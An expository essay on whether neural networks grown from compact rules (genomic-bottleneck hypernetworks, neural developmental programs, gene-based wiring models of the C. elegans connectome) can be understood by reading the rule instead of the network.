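Circuit analysis starts from the finished network. When a rule with a few hundred parameters grows a network with thousands of weights, an analyst could instead try to explain the rule, because there is much less to read. This works only if people can understand the rule and learn from it how the grown network performs its task.

### The case for explaining the process

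Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that people understand how a network was made far better than they understand the result. A network that learns to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code that students can follow, but training it produces millions of weights that nobody can summarise.

They attribute the difference to the source of the information. The code contains an architecture, a learning rule and an objective. The weights also contain what the network learned from its data, and much of that is arbitrary detail with no shorter description. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies either fact. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a comparable list for Go. Any short list leaves out a lot that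 would improve play, so a network that plays Go well probably has no short explanation either.

Part of Lillicrap and Kording's argument is dated, because they wrote before most of the circuit work on language models, which has since explained some individual behaviours. Their doubts about compact descriptions of whole networks have held up better, since preserving everything a large language model predicts about one word can take hundreds of thousands of neurons.

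The optimistic half of their argument doesn't transfer to growth rules, because a growth rule corresponds to the trained weights rather than the training code. In gradient training, people write the code, and information from the data ends up in the weights. When a growth rule evolves, people write the evolutionary algorithm and the scoring function, and information from the scores ends up in the rule. Since the search produces the rule, nobody has written it to be understandable.

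The pessimistic half of the argument doesn't fully apply to grown networks either. If a grown network learns nothing after it is built, all its information about the task must come from the rule, so a compact description of the network exists. The argument instead implies that short rules will do well on tasks that need little information and worse on tasks full of arbitrary detail. But a compact description may still be unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording note that researchers could not easily compress networks for ImageNet, a large photograph-recognition benchmark, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions.

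### Squeezing a network through a genomic bottleneck

The most direct tests of short rules come from brain-inspired work. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argued that the genome encodes most animal behaviour, and that it must compress the brain's wiring because the full diagram is far too complex to list. Zador called this constraint the genomic bottleneck. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that listing the human cortex's connections would take at least 10<sup>15</sup> bits, whereas the human genome holds about 10<sup>9</sup>.

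Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial version with two networks. The small "g-network" receives binary labels for two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them, much as HyperNEAT's CPPN does with positions. The large "p-network" uses those weights to perform the task. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the p-network briefly on the task.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights.
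3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximation.

Both networks learn by gradient descent, which the researchers chose over evolution because it is faster. They then measured how well the p-network performed with weights straight from the g-network, before any further training:

| Task | Weights in the p-network | Compression | Score straight from the rule | Score with ordinary training |
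| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits, smaller rule | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Compression also worked in video games. In BeamRider, the p-network had 3.3 million parameters and started with a nearly perfect score even at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated running cheetah, Shuvaev and colleagues highlight a milder 4.9-fold compression, where the starting score was close to the final one. Uncompressed training often produced cheetahs that tumbled or slid along on their backs, but cheetahs controlled by the compressed networks ran normally.

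The image results fit the prediction about arbitrary detail fairly well. A rule with 1,973 parameters reduced accuracy by four percentage points on digits, while a rule with about 15,000 reduced it by 13 on photographs. The two p-networks had different architectures, though, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

The compression ratios make the rules look more impressive than they are, because the p-networks were larger than necessary. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network with no hidden layer and only 7,840 weights classifies 93% of the same digits correctly. The 1,973-parameter rule is about a quarter of that size. An analyst who only wanted a compact digit recogniser to study could train a small one directly.

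Shuvaev and colleagues examined the weights that the g-network generated, but did not try to explain the g-network. They used multidimensional scaling, a method for finding a few underlying patterns in a large set of numbers. It took fewer patterns to describe the generated weights than those of an ordinary network. The patterns in the generated weights resembled filters for stripes or edges, while the ordinary network's looked more like templates for particular digits. The generated wiring was therefore simpler but not necessarily easier to interpret, because someone who wants to know how a network recognises a 7 might learn more from a template of a 7 than from an edge filter.

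The g-network would be hard to read directly because its labels for the 800 hidden neurons are binary numbers assigned in an arbitrary order. Pixel labels encode position, but a g-network weight on the fourth digit of a hidden neuron's label has no obvious meaning. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest making the g-network sparse, so that only a few labels interact, but they had not tried it.

They learned something about what the rules contained by reusing them on other tasks. With a rule trained on digits, a network learned pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. With the photograph rule, using only the part for the first two layers helped a network learn to read house numbers faster than copying the original weights did. Using the part for the last two layers slowed learning. The early layers of the rule evidently held general visual features, and the late ones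 held details of the original task. These results show where the reusable information is, but not how the network uses it.

### What the bottleneck does to wiring

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the encoding better than most of the evolutionary work. Its networks learned to remember a stream of bits. In one task, the network had to report the parity of the last two bits, the last three, and so on, up to 40 in some tests. Each network was a chain of identical modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. Gradient descent either set the connections from one module to the next directly or trained a g-network that generated them.

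In the directly trained networks, the connections leading into one module were only weakly correlated with those leading into another, with average correlations of 0.05 to 0.14. In the generated networks, the correlations were 0.67 to 0.90. The connections between two modules also had a simpler structure. Three to seven components were enough to reconstruct 90% of the generated matrix, even with 80 neurons per module, while a random matrix of that size needs about 40.

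Both versions used gradient descent, the same tasks and the same modules, so this is good evidence that a compact rule can itself make wiring more repetitive. It also suggests that the generated connections carry only a few main signals from each module to the next. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives an example of how much this can help an analyst. Low-rank wiring confined the activity of a simulated network of 5,000 neurons to six dimensions, which the researchers could recover from recordings of its spontaneous activity. But unlike Hamidi's, that network was linear. Hamidi and colleagues leave the question of how their networks compute parity to future work.

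### Neural developmental programs

Neural developmental programs are a harder case. The rule is itself a set of neural networks and is often larger than the network it grows, so an analyst who switched to the rule would often have more to read. The gradient-trained versions are larger still. Najarro and colleagues used a program with 11,223 parameters to grow a 31-neuron network that balanced a pole perfectly, and one with 13,739 parameters to grow a 98-neuron network that recognised 93% of small images of digits.

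The gradient-trained version makes the states that guide growth slightly easier to interpret. The first number in each neuron's state is the neuron's bias and the second sets its activation function, but the rest have no assigned meaning.

Watching a network grow is easier than reading the program that grows it. In *HyperNCA*, Najarro and colleagues saw the weights of a walking controller settle quickly into a global pattern, which later steps mostly refined. *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* shows how much such observations can explain. The researchers tracked how much the neurons' states differed and found that the states tended to become identical within the first few steps of growth, after which the weights exploded or nearly vanished.

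The researchers tried two remedies. The first gave each starting neuron a permanent identity that its descendants inherited. The programs solved all four control tasks with these identities and made no progress on any without them. The second, lateral inhibition, stopped a neuron's neighbours from acting for two steps after it acted. This preserved diversity even without permanent identities.

This counts as an explanation because it identified a cause and led to a change that fixed the problem. It explains why growth fails, but it doesn't show how a successful network controls a walking robot. The programs performed about as well as a one-step encoding that set all the weights at once, so on those tasks growth over time made the rule harder to study without a measurable benefit.

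In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) kept the growth rule active throughout the agent's life, which made it harder to separate from the network. The rule is a program with 1,854 parameters that can add, remove and adjust connections in response to activity and rewards. One task placed food at either end of a row of five cells and sometimes switched ends. The network often added connections to the output for the side where the food had last been and removed connections to the other output. This pattern is easy to understand, but the researchers found it by following the wiring over time, not by reading the program.

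They also noticed that most changes happened during short critical periods. When they ran one evolved program from 1,000 random starting points, failures tended to follow an unusual turn in development during such a period. But they saw no structure in the grown networks, and separate evolutionary runs varied so much that they found it difficult to draw general conclusions about the learning mechanisms. Understanding one program might therefore be little help in understanding another.

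Lillicrap and Kording's concern about data applies fully here, because a network that keeps rewiring itself in response to experience contains information that was never in its rule. The rule also describes a network incompletely when it leaves weights to chance. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic version of the genomic bottleneck that encodes a probability distribution for each weight, so someone who reads the rule learns what such networks have in common but not the exact wiring of any one of them.

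### Genetic wiring rules in a worm

Biologists face the reverse problem, because they have the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and want to infer the rules that produced it. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the worm's genome could hold about 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits. A table of all possible connections between its neurons needs only about 90,000 bits, or a few times more with connection strengths, so the genome's size doesn't require the wiring to be compressed.

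In *A Genetic Model of the Connectome*, Barabási and Barabási (2020) argue that the genome probably doesn't specify each connection separately, because cells would need an implausible number of regulatory proteins to store the address of every partner. They propose that each rule recognises a few active genes in the sending neuron and a few in the receiving neuron, and can connect every pair that matches. If four neurons match the first condition and two match the second, the rule produces eight connections. This pattern, in which every member of one group connects to every member of another, is called a biclique.

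The worm's wiring map, with 279 neurons and 3,503 links, contained 173 bicliques with three senders and six receivers, compared with an average of 0.91 in random networks where each neuron kept its number of connections. About 95% of the worm's synapses belonged to at least one biclique of a type that was significantly more common than expected by chance.

This strongly suggests that the wiring isn't random, but it is weaker evidence that a short set of genetic rules produced it. The search found 9,431 bicliques that could not be made larger, far more than the number of links, so they overlap heavily. The comparison with random networks also left out neurons' positions. Neighbouring neurons touch many of the same cells, which could produce some bicliques without any shared genetic rule.

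Kovács, Barabási and Barabási (2020), in *Uncovering the genetic blueprint of the C. elegans nervous system*, dealt with location by considering which neurons touch. They wrote the wiring as a product of matrices:

$$B = X O X^{\top}$$

Here *B* lists the connections, *X* lists which genes each neuron expresses, and *O* lists which pairs of genes allow a connection. Given *B* and *X*, the task is to find *O*. Usually, infinitely many solutions exist. If two genes are always active in the same neurons, for instance, no wiring diagram can show which of them is responsible. Kovács and colleagues therefore looked for an *O* that fitted the data well while keeping its entries small, by minimising

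$$\lVert B - XOX^{\top}\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert O\rVert^2$$

where α sets how strongly the method prefers small entries.

With about 20,000 genes and only 300 neurons, a model could have fitted almost anything. The search was therefore limited to gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, and to the 25 innexin proteins that form them. The method found 19 interactions between innexins, five of which were already supported by earlier experiments. The other 14 are predictions that biologists can test.

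These rules are much easier to read than a g-network. Each one means that a neuron with protein *a* can form a junction with a neighbour that has protein *b*. But infinitely many solutions are possible, and the one chosen is chosen partly for its simplicity, while the rules that evolved needn't be simple. People who evolve artificial networks don't have this problem because they already have the true rule.

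### A readable rule for an artificial network

Barabási and colleagues used the same formula to generate artificial networks, again training the rule by gradient descent. In their spatial version, the neurons lie on a grid, and each "gene" is a round patch that is most active at its centre and fades with distance. In each layer, two numbers set the patch's position and one sets its width. A shared table *O* sets how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. A rule of this kind classified more than 80% of handwritten digits correctly with about 155 trained parameters, a roughly 4,000-fold compression of the network's more than 600,000 weights. The parameter count apparently excludes a fixed random table for the ten output neurons.

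Part of this network's computation follows directly from the rule. If pixel *i* has brightness *p*<sub>i</sub> and expresses gene *a* with strength *X*<sub>ia</sub>, the total brightness under that gene's patch is

$$s_a = \sum_i X_{ia}\, p_i$$

and hidden neuron *j* receives

$$\sum_b X_{jb} \sum_a O_{ab}\, s_a$$

Each of the 784 hidden neurons therefore receives a mixture of the same few patch readings. A rule with 155 parameters can include about ten genes, so the first layer measures the brightness of about ten blurry patches of the image. Barabási and colleagues found that the patches spread out to cover the image, and that with few genes they concentrated on its centre, where most of the information is.

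An analyst looking only at the wiring would see 614,656 connections from pixels to hidden neurons. Measuring modularity wouldn't help much, because it barely changed while the spatial rule was being trained. Reading the rule is clearly better in this case. It works because the experimenters chose a form in which every parameter has a meaning, and because the first layer sums its inputs before applying any nonlinearity. Working out how the hidden neurons then distinguish a 4 from a 9 would still require studying the network.

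Even when a rule is in a readable form, an analyst can predict little about what it will build from its type, and has to look at the particular rule. *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* (2021) found that simple genetic wiring rules could reliably produce feed-forward networks, hierarchical networks, or scale-free networks, in which a few neurons have very many connections.

### From the rule to the computation

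A readable rule may not explain what the network does. Innexin rules may show why two of the worm's neurons are connected, but not what signals pass between them or why those signals matter. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome*, notes that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown after decades of work on its wiring. The wiring does help at a coarse level, since Emmons divided it into ten communities that correspond to broad categories of behaviour. But *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concludes that the wiring cannot predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

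The worm is hard to understand partly because information is missing, such as the strength of many connections and how each neuron responds to its inputs. This information is available for artificial networks, but having it doesn't by itself explain how they work. Fehrman and colleagues had the full rule for their simulated fish, but still had to remove its late-appearing neurons to find out that some of the best controllers hardly needed them.

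Changing a rule is also harder to interpret than deleting a connection, because one parameter can affect all the wiring. In Shuvaev and colleagues' digit experiment, adding 0.01 to the final bias of one g-network would add 0.01 to all 627,200 weights between the pixels and the hidden neurons. If the network then failed, the analyst would not know which of those weight changes caused the failure.

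The effect of that change is easy to describe, but growth can amplify a small change in less predictable ways, because an early cell division affects every later one. In cellular encoding, for example, reordering three divisions can turn a fully connected block of eight neurons into four separate pairs. No one seems to have measured how sensitive neural developmental programs are to small changes in their parameters, though weight sweeps could test this. Sweeps worked well on Picbreeder's CPPNs because people could see the effect in a picture, but for a grown controller the analyst would have to regrow the network and test its behaviour at every step.

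*Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, gave a more general warning about inferring function from structure. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old computer chip while it ran three video games. They had the chip's complete wiring and could record or disable any transistor. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game but not the others. Those transistors performed basic operations, such as parts of addition, that the chip can use for any program, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were specialised for that game. The methods found real patterns in the chip but did not recover how it processes information, which its engineers already knew.

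If a growth rule builds eight copies of a small group of neurons, an analyst could wrongly assume that all eight have the same function. The copies share the same wiring, but they may function differently because each may receive different inputs. The rule is still useful for choosing which groups to compare. The analyst could work out what one copy does by patching or lesioning it, then check whether the same explanation holds for the other seven.
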